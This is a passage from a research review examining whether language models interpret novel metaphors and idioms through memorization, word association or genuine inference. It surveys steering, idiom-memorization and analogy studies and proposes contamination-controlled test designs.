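
Here h is the original list of activations, each μ is an average, and α sets the strength of the change. Changing the activations this way is called steering. A second method used training to find 16 or 32 directions that controlled the label. On a sample of sentences the models had mislabelled, the two methods corrected 45% to 91% of the labels, depending on the model and the method.

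A model may have a single general signal for metaphor or a separate one for each kind. Li and colleagues compared directions trained on eight kinds of adjectives together, such as adjectives of taste and texture, with directions trained on one kind at a time. The general directions usually worked better, but they were also trained on more data. When the researchers reduced that data for one model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the general directions were still clearly better for five kinds but clearly worse for adjectives of light and temperature. The signal therefore seems to be partly general.

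Steering also changed what the models wrote, though less reliably. When prompted for the meaning of "icy" in a sentence about an icy pavement, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced "extremely cold and slippery" without steering and "extremely cold and unfriendly" with it. For "clear" describing a broth, steering changed the explanation from "transparent and free from impurities" to "transparent and easy to understand". At the steering strength that worked best on average, between 12% and 52% of literal explanations became metaphorical. Changing metaphorical explanations into literal ones worked only 3% to 28% of the time.

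These experiments show that the models carry a signal about whether a word is metaphorical and that the signal affects their output. They don't show how a model finds a particular meaning. The steering vector is an average over many sentences, so it can hardly contain the meaning "unfriendly" for "icy" and "easy to understand" for "clear". Those meanings must come from what the model has already learned about each adjective, and both are standard dictionary senses. A model that only switched between a word's stored literal and figurative senses would produce the same results.

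The steered answer gives the usual figurative sense of "icy", even though the word describes pavement and that sense doesn't fit. A word used in a new metaphor has no established figurative sense to switch to, so the model has to get the meaning in some other way.

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, reports evidence against a single signal for figurative language. Tuomi gave Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, pairs of prompts that used the same adjective, literally in one and metaphorically in the other. One prompt described ice as extremely cold and continued "The temperature was". The other described a reception at a party as extremely cold and continued "The atmosphere was". Tuomi then subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and converted the difference into words, which showed what the model treated differently.

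The metaphorical side gave words such as "tense" and "mood" for "cold", "sarcastic" for "sharp", and "gifted" for "bright". Tuomi concludes that each adjective leads to its own subject, with no general figurative signal. But the prompts mentioned the subjects, so a model that reads "The atmosphere was" will predict a word like "tense" whether or not it has interpreted "cold". The method also reveals only differences that correspond to particular words, as Tuomi acknowledges, so it could miss a general signal.

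The two studies may therefore be compatible. A model could have both a general signal that a word is figurative and separate links from "cold" to mood and from "bright" to intelligence. Such links are associations of the kind Kintsch's program uses, and in these examples they are all conventional.

A model may also use several methods at once. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on the internal workings of models makes it increasingly hard to see them as mere imitators. They add that models, unlike people, use many mechanisms in parallel. If so, a model might interpret one metaphor by association and another by matching relations, or use both for the same metaphor.

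### Is association already generalization?

There is a good case that reading a new metaphor from stored word associations is generalization. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) presents the method behind Kintsch's vectors as a theory of how people know so much from so little information. On this view, a learner who combines many small facts about word use gains knowledge that no single text contained. Kintsch's program had no association between lawyers and sharks but still produced a sensible vector for the two together, which would count as generalization to a new pairing.

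In Kintsch's account, we understand literal language the same way we understand the shark metaphor. When we read that a colour runs, we select a few properties of running and ignore the rest. If combining word meanings like this doesn't count as generalization for new metaphors, it is hard to see why it should count for new literal sentences.

The opposing view is that understanding a metaphor requires mapping relations from one domain to another. Closeness between vectors doesn't record *how* two things are related. Kintsch acknowledges that his vectors place "shark" near "fins", "fish" and "diver" without recording that a shark has fins, is a fish and endangers divers. Such a system can link a lawyer with viciousness without representing whom the lawyer is vicious to or why.

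In *LLMs are metaphor machines*, Rettberg (2026) extends the criticism to current models, arguing that they generate text from similarity and association instead of causal logic. Rettberg's examples include stories that avoid their central theme and citations of real works that don't support the claim. These examples show that association can cause errors, but not that models have only association to work with. In November 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture about polyhedra, which would be hard to do by association alone.

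Associations and relations are also not sharply separate, because statistics about which words occur together can capture some relations. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Rettberg points out that this has the same form as a kind of metaphor that Aristotle described. The cup is to Dionysus as the shield is to Ares, so a poet can call the cup "the shield of Dionysus". But someone has already chosen the three starting words for the arithmetic, whereas a reader of Aristotle's metaphor has to think of Ares without help.

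A program built on associations may also work better when it uses the relations between them. *Computational Implementation of a Model of Category-Theoretic Metaphor Comprehension* (2026) compares two ways of matching the associations of a metaphor's source and target. Matching the links between associated ideas tended to fit people's interpretations better than matching the ideas one by one.

The dispute is partly about how to use a word, but the two processes should also lead to different behaviour. Consider another invented metaphor, "A teenage heartbreak is a fire drill." A heartbreak and a fire drill have hardly any properties in common. The point is that an early and fairly harmless experience prepares someone for a worse one:

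- Fire drill: *prepares for*(drill, fire)
- Heartbreak: *prepares for*(teenage heartbreak, a more serious loss later)

Word associations suggest a different reading. English speakers often describe love as a fire, with sparks, old flames and burning passion. A program that looked for words close to both "fire drill" and "heartbreak" might well find "burning" or "passion" and conclude that young love is intense. But it might also find "practice", which is close to "drill". So a model that answers "heartbreak is practice" could have either used word associations or worked out the metaphor.

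A follow-up question about what the fire corresponds to better separates the two ways of reading. A reader who has matched the relations will say it is a more serious loss that hasn't happened yet, such as a divorce, while one who relies on associations is more likely to say love or passion. Kintsch's program could not represent the right answer, because an average of vectors doesn't record which event prepares someone for the other.

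A model that gives the right answer has done more than combine words associated with each of the metaphor's two terms. Its training data may still have helped, because people often explain vaccination as a fire drill for the immune system. If the model had already learned from such examples that a fire drill can stand for any harmless rehearsal of a danger, it only had to work out which danger a teenage heartbreak rehearses.

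## Do models do worse on expressions they have not memorized?

Another way to study the role of memory is to sort expressions by whether a model remembers them, then compare how well it understands each group. The Serbian metaphors were instead sorted by what is online. A model that could only repeat stored explanations should do badly on expressions it doesn't remember.

Most of this work uses idioms. They are conventional, so they can't directly show how a model handles a new metaphor, but their fixed wording makes recall easy to test. For example, only someone who knows the idiom would reliably finish "crying over spilt" with "milk" rather than "wine".

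Idioms also vary in how easily someone who has never heard them could work them out. Nothing about "kick the bucket" suggests dying. But Indonesians say that the rice has become porridge when it is too late to undo something, and a foreigner could probably guess the meaning, because nobody can turn porridge back into rice. The Indonesian example comes from *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (Liu, Koto and colleagues, 2023).

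### Finishing the idiom

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) set two conditions for counting the completion of a phrase as recall. The missing word must be the only correct continuation in any context, and it must not be guessable from just part of the phrase. "It's raining cats and" fails the second condition, because "cats" alone suggests "dogs". A large version of GPT-2 completed 48% of the 814 English idioms that remained after they filtered out such cases.

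Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, applied the same idea to 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Their strict filters left 2,114 of the 9,766 English idioms for testing GPT-4o. They counted an idiom as memorized if GPT-4o produced the start of the last word in at least one of five attempts.

They then tested comprehension with multiple-choice questions. Each question gave the whole idiom and five possible meanings. Two of the wrong answers were close to the idiom's wording, and the other two were close to its real meaning. The model saw each question three times with the options in different orders, and got credit only if it was right every time. Guessing independently each time would earn credit on (1/5)<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%, of questions.

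These are the English results for the four models, all from 2024.

| Model | Idioms memorized | Accuracy, memorized | Accuracy, not memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 96.44% | 90.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.8% | 95.74% | 91.04% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.7% | 93.40% | 77.57% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 80.4% | 86.93% | 73.64% |

All four models did better on memorized idioms in all six languages, and every difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o's gap was only six points, but it made nearly three times as many mistakes on the other idioms (70 of 731) as on the memorized ones (26 of 731).

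Still, GPT-4o understood nine out of ten idioms that it couldn't finish, so a model can evidently understand an idiom without being able to recite it.

(The first column of figures is a poor guide to which model memorizes most. For Qwen and Aya, Kim and colleagues counted an idiom as memorized if the right word was among the model's five likeliest continuations, which is a different test from the one they used for GPT-4o and DeepSeek.)

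### What a failed completion leaves open

It would be easy to read 90.42% as GPT-4o's accuracy on idioms it had never seen. That would be a mistake, for several reasons.

A failed completion doesn't prove that the text was absent from the training data, as with the Serbian poems, and Haviv and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The English idioms in Kim and colleagues' collection also come from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary that lists each idiom with its definition and that developers very probably train on.

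A model may also have stored an idiom's meaning without its exact wording. Many people would hesitate over the last word of "make a mountain out of a" but recognize the complete idiom at once. The comprehension questions show the complete idiom, so they give the model more cues for recall than the completion test does.

Let s be the share of "unmemorized" idioms whose meanings GPT-4o had in fact stored, and suppose it does as well on these as on the memorized ones. Then

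0.904 = s × 0.964 + (1 − s) × x

where x is its accuracy on idioms whose meanings it really had to work out. If s is one half, x is about 84%. If s is 80%, x is only about 66%. Nobody knows the true value of s, so the published score is compatible with quite different levels of ability.

The Chinese results suggest that s can be large. DeepSeek-V3 scored 93% on the Chinese idioms it couldn't finish, Qwen2.5-32B scored 88%, and GPT-4o scored 80%. DeepSeek and Qwen come from Chinese companies and have presumably trained on much more Chinese, so they may have learned more of the idioms' meanings. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model with high accuracy on unmemorized idioms may instead be working out their meanings from the words or from broader knowledge of the language. But if Chinese idioms were easy to work out, GPT-4o should have done well on them too.

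Differences in frequency could instead make memorization look more helpful than it is. Common idioms are easier to memorize, but they also appear in more explanations and more sentences that make their meaning clear. A model might therefore understand them better even if remembering the exact wording did not help. Kim and colleagues did not compare idioms of equal frequency, so the gap between memorized and unmemorized idioms may be partly due to frequency.

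An earlier study by Liu, Koto and colleagues found a weaker link between memorizing an expression's wording and understanding its meaning. They gave the last-word test to models of up to 70 billion parameters, using proverbs in six languages, and then asked what a speaker meant by each proverb in a short conversation. Models that had memorized more proverbs were not reliably better at interpreting them. These models are now old and the questions had only two options, so the result doesn't refute Kim and colleagues' finding. But it does show that whether a model can complete a proverb is a doubtful sign of whether it understands it.

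### Can models work out an idiom's meaning?

Kim and colleagues looked for signs of inference in three ways. First, they had each model rate how far an idiom's meaning follows from its words, from 1 (not at all) to 5. "Paint a rosy picture", meaning to describe a situation optimistically, would get a fairly high rating. The idioms that GPT-4o answered correctly in English had an average rating of 2.69, compared with 2.09 for those it got wrong. Correctly answered idioms had the higher average for every model and language, though for Aya in Turkish the difference was small (3.12 compared with 3.07).

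They conclude that the models use the meanings of the parts. That may well be true, but each model rated the idioms after reading their meanings. An idiom can seem transparent once you know what it means, and a model that already knew the meaning might connect it to the parts more easily. Also, if models infer the meanings of idioms they haven't memorized, transparency should matter most for those idioms. The comparison can't show whether it does, because it averages memorized and unmemorized idioms together.

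Next they added an example sentence to each question. Accuracy rose for every model in all five languages that had example sentences. In English, GPT-4o rose from 91.5% to 95.2% and Qwen from 84.9% to 93.9%. The largest gains were in Korean and Turkish, where the models had done worst. Qwen's accuracy in Turkish rose from 37.3% to 69.2%.

An example sentence can help a reader infer what an expression means. The English example for "every dog has his day" continues "and I have had mine", which suggests that a "day" is something good that comes and goes. But the English examples come from the same dictionary entries as the definitions, so a model trained on an entry may recall the definition more easily when it also sees the sentence. Some of the gain may therefore come from recall rather than inference.

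Finally, they had the models reason before answering. Telling Qwen2.5 to think step by step in the language of the question lowered its accuracy in English, German, Chinese and Arabic and raised it in Korean and Turkish. QwQ-32B, a version of the same model with extra training in reasoning, did better than Qwen2.5 in all six languages when it could reason first and worse in all six when it couldn't.

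*Stands to Reason* (2025) found similarly mixed effects on a different task, deciding whether an expression is idiomatic or literal in context. Writing out a chain of reasoning lowered the average performance of smaller models and slightly raised that of larger ones. Most of these models' ability to handle idioms therefore doesn't seem to depend on explicit reasoning.

### Recall and context in 18 languages

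Newer models leave less room for a gap between memorized and unmemorized expressions. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects, not including English. Native speakers wrote the example sentences, so the sentences were not already online next to a definition, as dictionary examples are.

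In the study's memorization test, the models had to choose an idiom's figurative meaning from four options without any context. GPT-5.2 scored 89.3% and Gemini 95.0%. In the reasoning test, the prompt also included a context and the idiom's meaning in English, and their scores rose to 96.4% and 98.0%. A model could answer by matching the English definition to one of the options, so the higher scores are not evidence that it can infer a meaning from context.

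The study's main test is more useful here because it supplies a sentence or short dialogue but no definition. The table compares the main test's results for figurative uses with the results without context. "Resources" means how much digital text and other support a language has.

| Languages | GPT-5.2, no context | GPT-5.2, context | Gemini, no context | Gemini, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High resources (such as Russian) | 97.8% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
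| Medium (such as Vietnamese) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| Low (such as Yoruba) | 84.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 94.8% |

Context added less than three points in every case. The comparison probably understates the value of context, because the question without context asked specifically for the figurative meaning, which made it easier. Two of the four options were literal, so a model could discard those and have an even chance of guessing right. The question with context asked only what the phrase meant.

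The memorization test doesn't isolate memory either, because a model could pick the right meaning of the Indonesian idiom about porridge by reasoning about rice, even if the idiom never appeared in its training data.

The models did much worse when the context called for the literal meaning. In the high-resource languages, GPT-5.2 was right on 97.0% of figurative uses and 35.2% of literal ones, and Gemini on 98.6% and 40.2%. Some of the literal options fitted the sentences poorly because the annotators had written them for the dialogues, but this can hardly explain such a large difference, since native speakers averaged 94% on a sample of the questions in nine of the languages. The models seem to have favoured the established figurative meaning even when the context ruled it out, so memory can also lower a score.

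Almheiri and colleagues also tried steering two small models, towards "memorization" in some runs and towards "reasoning" in others. Both kinds of steering raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point, which they take as a sign that the two abilities are not cleanly separable. This is weak evidence, because for each language and task they reported the layer where steering worked best, out of at least 15 tried. The best of 15 layers would usually show a small gain by chance even if steering did nothing.

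### Phrases that hardly anyone has written

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using expressions that a model is unlikely to have seen, such as invented idioms. *Dancing with Deer* reports a small exploratory experiment in which GPT-4o could apply an invented idiom to a new situation once the prompt had given its meaning, but only people could reason about two such idioms in combination.

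Several older studies used noun compounds, pairs of nouns such as "chocolate bunny". English doesn't state how the nouns are related, so readers have to infer that the bunny is made of chocolate while a "chocolate box" usually contains it. Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, asked GPT-3 to explain 110 existing compounds and 105 that were rare or absent in C4, a large public collection of web text. Crowd workers accepted 95.64% of its explanations for the existing compounds and 83.81% for the rare or absent ones.

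GPT-3 did worse on the rare compounds but still better than people, whose explanations of them were acceptable 73.33% of the time. The people were crowd workers earning 12 cents an answer, and Coil and Shwartz think they might have done better with more time or a better incentive. GPT-3 once explained "chocolate crocodile" as "A large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa", which describes a crocodile but ignores the word "chocolate".

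Coil and Shwartz then checked how often three- to five-word sequences in GPT-3's explanations also occurred in C4. Of the sequences that did, 97% came from correct explanations for the existing compounds, compared with 80% for the rare ones. They conclude that copying helps less with new compounds, and that GPT-3's success owes much to copying whole or partial definitions.

The figures support little of that. Overall, about 96% of GPT-3's explanations of existing compounds were correct, as were about 84% of its explanations of rare ones. If overlap with C4 were unrelated to correctness, we would expect percentages close to these, and 97% and 80% are close. Short sequences can also overlap without copying, since any explanation of what something is made of will use phrases that are common on the web. Coil and Shwartz themselves note that the sequences in correct explanations of rare compounds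 tended not to appear in C4 at all, which is hard to reconcile with copying.

Li, Carlson and Potts were more sceptical about the same model in *Systematicity in GPT-3's Interpretation of Novel English Noun Compounds* (2022). People interpret new compounds such as "stew skillet" in highly consistent ways, apparently because they consider what kind of thing each noun names. GPT-3's interpretations were very similar to people's. To test whether GPT-3 used the same principles, the researchers made up nouns from random strings of letters, told the model whether each named a natural kind or an artefact, and put them into compounds. According to Coil and Shwartz, the test gave no evidence that GPT-3 used humanlike principles, and the model may have relied on what it had memorized about real words.

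Models do not always do worse on new phrases. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked models questions such as whether a homemade cat is a cat. Of their 798 adjective-noun pairs, 180 never occurred in C4. Almost all the models did as well on these as on common pairs, and the researchers conclude that the models work out the answers instead of recalling them.

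That is probably right, but the task was not very demanding. Ross and colleagues also tried a fixed rule based only on the adjective, which gave "definitely yes" for adjectives like "homemade" and "unsure" for adjectives like "fake". On a lenient measure, only one of the models did better than this rule. Whether the pair is new hardly matters when the adjective nearly determines the answer.

### Verbs kept out of fine-tuning

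Researchers can also keep some expressions out of a model's training, rather than look for ones it hasn't seen. Kurtyigit and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect metaphorical verbs. They held back 30 verbs, including "break", "rise" and "go", and compared them with 30 that remained in the fine-tuning data.

They report results as F1, which combines the share of detected metaphors that are real with the share of real metaphors that the model detects:

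F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

RoBERTa's F1 was 0.817 for verbs it had seen in fine-tuning and 0.672 for the others. The second score is barely above the 0.667 that a model would get by calling every verb metaphorical, since half the test sentences contained metaphors. Kurtyigit and colleagues instead compare it with 0.5 for random answers. Accuracy is easier to interpret because guessing would give about 50%. The published precision and recall give the following accuracies.

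| What the model could use | Verbs seen in fine-tuning | Verbs held back |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| The sentence with the verb hidden | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| The verb alone | 63.0% | 53.5% |

RoBERTa generalizes to the held-back verbs, since 72% is well above chance. When the verb was hidden, accuracy fell by eight points for the verbs it had been trained on and by only 2.5 for the held-back verbs. This supports Kurtyigit and colleagues' view that the model learns cues from the surrounding sentence that work for any verb, and also uses what it has learned about particular verbs when it can.

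However, RoBERTa still scored 5.5 points higher on the sentences with practised verbs when the verbs were hidden. The two sets contain different verbs, so those sentences may have been easier. If so, about half of the original 11-point advantage may have nothing to do with practice.

The experiment also did not control for what RoBERTa saw in its original training. Kurtyigit and colleagues found that a held-back verb's frequency in general English did not predict how well the model did on it (a correlation of −0.13), and they take this as evidence that earlier exposure did not explain the result. But verbs such as "make", "put" and "feel" are all common. RoBERTa must have seen each of them many times, so differences in frequency among them may not matter much.

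Detecting a metaphor is also much easier than interpreting it. Even with "absorbed" hidden, a model could guess that "The committee absorbed the cost" contains a metaphor, because people often use physical verbs figuratively when they write about committees and costs. RoBERTa classified 69.5% of the held-back verbs correctly when they were hidden in this way, although without the verb it had too little information to interpret the metaphor.

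## What test would give clearer evidence?

In most studies, a model could have reached the same answer by recall, by word association or by working out the meaning. A clearer test would make these three methods lead to different answers. Testers can do this by changing the facts behind a metaphor, controlling what the model trains on, and writing better test items.

### Sharks that share their food

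A test could use an invented passage in which the sharks around Orrin Island are timid, flee from anything larger than a crab, and leave most of each catch for other fish. The islanders have never heard of any other kind of shark. Mara, who has just moved there, needs a lawyer, and an islander tells her that the lawyer by the harbour is a shark. The test question is whether she should hire him if she expects a bitter fight in court.

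On Orrin Island the answer is no, because the islander means the lawyer is timid and gives too much away, though it might well be yes anywhere else. A program like Kintsch's, which combines stored associations, would still link the lawyer with viciousness and get the answer wrong.

But a model could also answer correctly just because the passage is full of words about timidity, which push it towards "no". *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tests for this problem. In an imagined scenario about vegetarians, for example, a model may prefer the word "cabbages" only because "vegetarians" is nearby. The researchers therefore kept the imagined scenario but made the next sentence about the real world, where the ordinary answer is correct. Most of the models they tested, all now old, changed their preferences only slightly, so those preferences had come largely from the cue words. GPT-3 was somewhat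 more sensitive to the difference.

The island passage needs the same check. In a second version, a visitor who knows only ordinary sharks calls the lawyer a shark. The passage still describes timid sharks, but the correct answer becomes yes. If a model gets credit only for answering both versions correctly, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and it can't pass by relying on the usual association or the cue words alone.

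"Shark" is not an ideal source, though, because it already has a figurative sense. A reader might reasonably assume that English-speaking islanders use the word as everyone else does. Almheiri and colleagues found that even recent models often stick to an idiom's established meaning when the context rules it out, so a wrong answer here might reflect only this tendency.

### An animal that doesn't exist

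A clearer test would use a metaphor that draws on something invented, because the model can't have stored anything about it. Suppose a passage describes brellicks, small grey animals that live alone, and includes the sentence "When the burrows flood, brellicks dig out the rabbits." Someone then remarks, "My accountant is a brellick." The natural reading is that the accountant rescues people in trouble. The invented name needs some care, because the model might associate a word like "velk" with "elk".

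This test is harder than the one in *Dancing with Deer*, where the prompt gave the figurative meaning of each invented idiom. Here the prompt describes only the animal and its habits, and the model has to decide which details matter (its grey colour presumably doesn't).

A model could still rely on associations between the other words, since "dig out" and "flood" suggest rescue whatever a brellick is. The tester can control for this by swapping the roles: "When the burrows flood, the rabbits dig out brellicks." The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that averaged word vectors would produce the same result for both. But the accountant changes from a rescuer into someone who keeps needing rescue. To answer correctly both times, a model has to track who does what to whom. A follow-up question could ask what the flood stands for, perhaps an unexpected tax bill.

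The tester can remove the passage as a control. A good answer is then that there is no way to tell what the remark about the accountant means.

The philosopher Max Black's *More about Metaphor* (1977) gives a reason to think that a metaphor with made-up facts is still a real metaphor. In Black's account, a metaphor applies a set of implications about the source to the target. These are usually things that everyone in a community believes, but a speaker can also introduce new ones. Even Black's example of a failed metaphor, "A chair is a syllogism", fails only without a specially constructed context.

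No one seems to have published a metaphor test of this kind. The closest is the word-substitution probe by Ye and colleagues, who varied whether the model saw the context but did not vary the facts about the source.

### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

Researchers have argued for years about altered tests of analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on most of the analogy problems they tested. In one type of problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m.

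Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that such problems might have been in GPT-3's training data, since some web pages discuss them. They scrambled the alphabet to begin x y l k w b f, and used steps of two letters instead of one. In this alphabet, x y l k changes to x y l b, because b comes two places after k. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students remained accurate. GPT-3 did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the problem.

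Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and language models on analogy problems using 28 scrambled alphabets and several made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. The gap between people and GPT-4 was much smaller on problems that required one more kind of generalization, such as from letters to numbers, where people scored 35.8% and GPT-4 scored 27.1%.

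Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting. A solver has to count along a list to find the letter two places after k, and language models of the time counted badly. GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time.

GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the scrambled problems without help. When it could write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions, its accuracy did not differ reliably from people's (P = 0.92). When the researchers told this version not to run code, it solved 22.5%. This is good evidence that looking up positions was a large part of the difficulty.

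Lewis and Mitchell had already answered a preprint of this reply. They argue that many of the problems require only the next or previous letter, not letter positions. GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter in their altered alphabets, and it gave the correct previous letter at least 97% of the time. They also think code turns an unfamiliar letter problem into a familiar number problem. Webb and colleagues accept that description but point out that people solve unfamiliar problems in the same way.

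Another of Lewis and Mitchell's results is harder to explain by counting. In a digit matrix, the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid. In the original problems, that entry was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. In a separate check, GPT-4 located the missing entry correctly all nine times. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's accuracy (79.2%), so unfamiliar symbols weren't the problem here.

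Even this drop may not show a lack of analogical ability. A gap at the end lets a model continue the pattern, which is what it learned to do in training. GPT-4 was also prompted to give only the answer, so it couldn't write out intermediate steps.

Newer models have made the dispute largely outdated. In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave five models scrambled-alphabet problems (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*).

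| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues averaged 51.5% on problems with steps of two letters. GPT-5.4 did far better, so poor performance on these problems was a weakness of particular models, not of language models in general. However, Long and colleagues used a single scrambled alphabet, apparently the one Hodel and West published in 2023, so the problems may no longer be new to the models. A new alphabet would be easy to make, as there are about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> ways to order 26 letters.

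### Other reasons to fail an altered test

Some of the wrong answers in this dispute were defensible. In one example from the preprint of Webb, Holyoak and Lu's (2024) reply, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but "swap the second and fourth letters" fits equally well and gives a different answer for the next string. GPT-4 with code failed all ten problems that required repairing a sequence with steps of two letters, but all ten answers followed a valid alternative rule. Two years later, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7% on the same type of problem. They may have failed for the same reason, but the scores can't confirm this because Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer.

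Metaphors leave even more room for a second reasonable answer. An islander who calls a lawyer a shark could mean that the lawyer is timid or that he is generous. The test should accept both readings and ask a question that has the same answer under either one.

A model may also reject the invented facts. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) includes a prompt that states that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asks who lives in Russia. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, replied that Li Wei does not live in Russia, because the name is Chinese. A model that did this with Orrin Island would fail for a reason unrelated to the metaphor. The tester can check for this by first asking a literal question, such as whether the island's sharks are timid.

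This kind of interference affects people too. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) note that people reason more reliably when a problem's content supports the correct conclusion. Some readers will therefore also get the island lawyer example wrong, so a model's score on altered metaphors is hard to interpret without a human score on the same items.

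### Controlling what a model has seen

Altered facts can show that a model is able to use new information about a metaphor's source. But a researcher has to control what the model is trained on to measure how much its success with ordinary metaphors depends on explanations in its training data.

The simplest design uses two copies of an open model and a set of private metaphors. Copy A trains on explanations of half the metaphors and copy B on explanations of the other half. Both copies then interpret all of them, so every metaphor gets one score from a copy that saw its explanation and one from a copy that didn't:

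effect of exposure = average over metaphors of (score with exposure − score without)

An easy metaphor raises both of its scores, so it doesn't distort the difference between them. Practice in explaining metaphors doesn't distort it either, because both copies had the same amount.

Singh used this design in *LeakScale*, published in September 2026, with database queries and short Python programs instead of metaphors. Each of the 2,048 tasks offered four possible values, and only a private, arbitrary record determined which was correct, so a model that hadn't been trained on the record could only guess. Singh trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify an existing model, for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. The training data for each adapter included the records for half the tasks, with each record repeated 64 times.

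| Model and type of task | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming the data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

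All twelve gains were statistically reliable. Since they survive rewording, paraphrasing a metaphor benchmark is unlikely to decontaminate it.

The size of the gains is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary contamination, because Singh apparently ran the adapters at only about 28% to 44% of full strength, and a few dozen repetitions just before a test are very different from one web page among trillions of tokens. Singh also trained only one adapter for each combination of model, type of task and half of the tasks, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the results.

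Metaphors also differ from Singh's tasks because a model can work out the answer without having seen it. This makes the score without exposure the more interesting figure. If exposure raises the score from 85% to 90%, memory has added five points to an ability the model already had, but a rise from near chance to 90% would mean that the model's success depends on memory.

The same design could also measure how far exposure spreads. Suppose the test item is "A cemetery is a sad theatre". Different copies could train on:

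- an explanation of that sentence
- the sentence itself, without an explanation
- an explanation of "The graveyard is a playhouse of grief"
- explanations of other metaphors that describe a life as a play
- explanations of unrelated metaphors

If the playhouse explanation helps as much as an explanation of the sentence itself, the exact wording hardly matters. If training on metaphors about life as a play helps more than training on unrelated metaphors, the model is extending a conceptual mapping. If a copy trained on unrelated metaphors does better than one trained on no metaphors, that gain comes from practice with the task.

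No published experiment seems to have done this with metaphors. Spiesberger and colleagues came close with reasoning problems when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half a benchmark. Singh describes work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who put different numbers of copies of a mathematics test into a model's training data and found that the effect depended on the number of copies. Running a metaphor version on a small open model would be affordable. The results might not hold for the strongest models, which only their developers could retrain in this way.

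### Better metaphors, and what they cost

Both kinds of experiment need good metaphors that are not in any model's training data. Researchers could commission them from poets and keep them off the web. The poets should write down what each metaphor means in advance, so that nobody can adjust the answer after reading a model's interpretation. But testing a closed model requires sending the metaphors to its developer, so they are safe to use only once unless the developer agrees not to train on them.

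Aptness is the harder problem, since metaphors written for experiments tend to lack it. Ichien and colleagues got better material from the Serbian poems, but preparing it took a lot of work. The 55 items required a literary expert and translators, 235 Serbian speakers to rate the originals, and another 252 people to rate the translations.

A researcher could commission more metaphors than the test needs and keep only those that people rate as apt. If one in four passed, the researcher would have to commission 1,200 to get 300. But the most apt metaphors may be the ones that other writers have already thought of, as "Love is radiance" suggests, so the researcher would still need to search for earlier versions of each one that passed.

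The test should also use each source word in a literal sentence and a meaningless one. The study by Lai, Curran and Menn is a good example to follow. According to Momen and colleagues, it included a literal sentence with the same word for each pair of conventional and novel metaphors. With that comparison, the word's rarity can't explain a lower score on the novel metaphor. The meaningless sentence would show whether the model also treats nonsense as meaningful.

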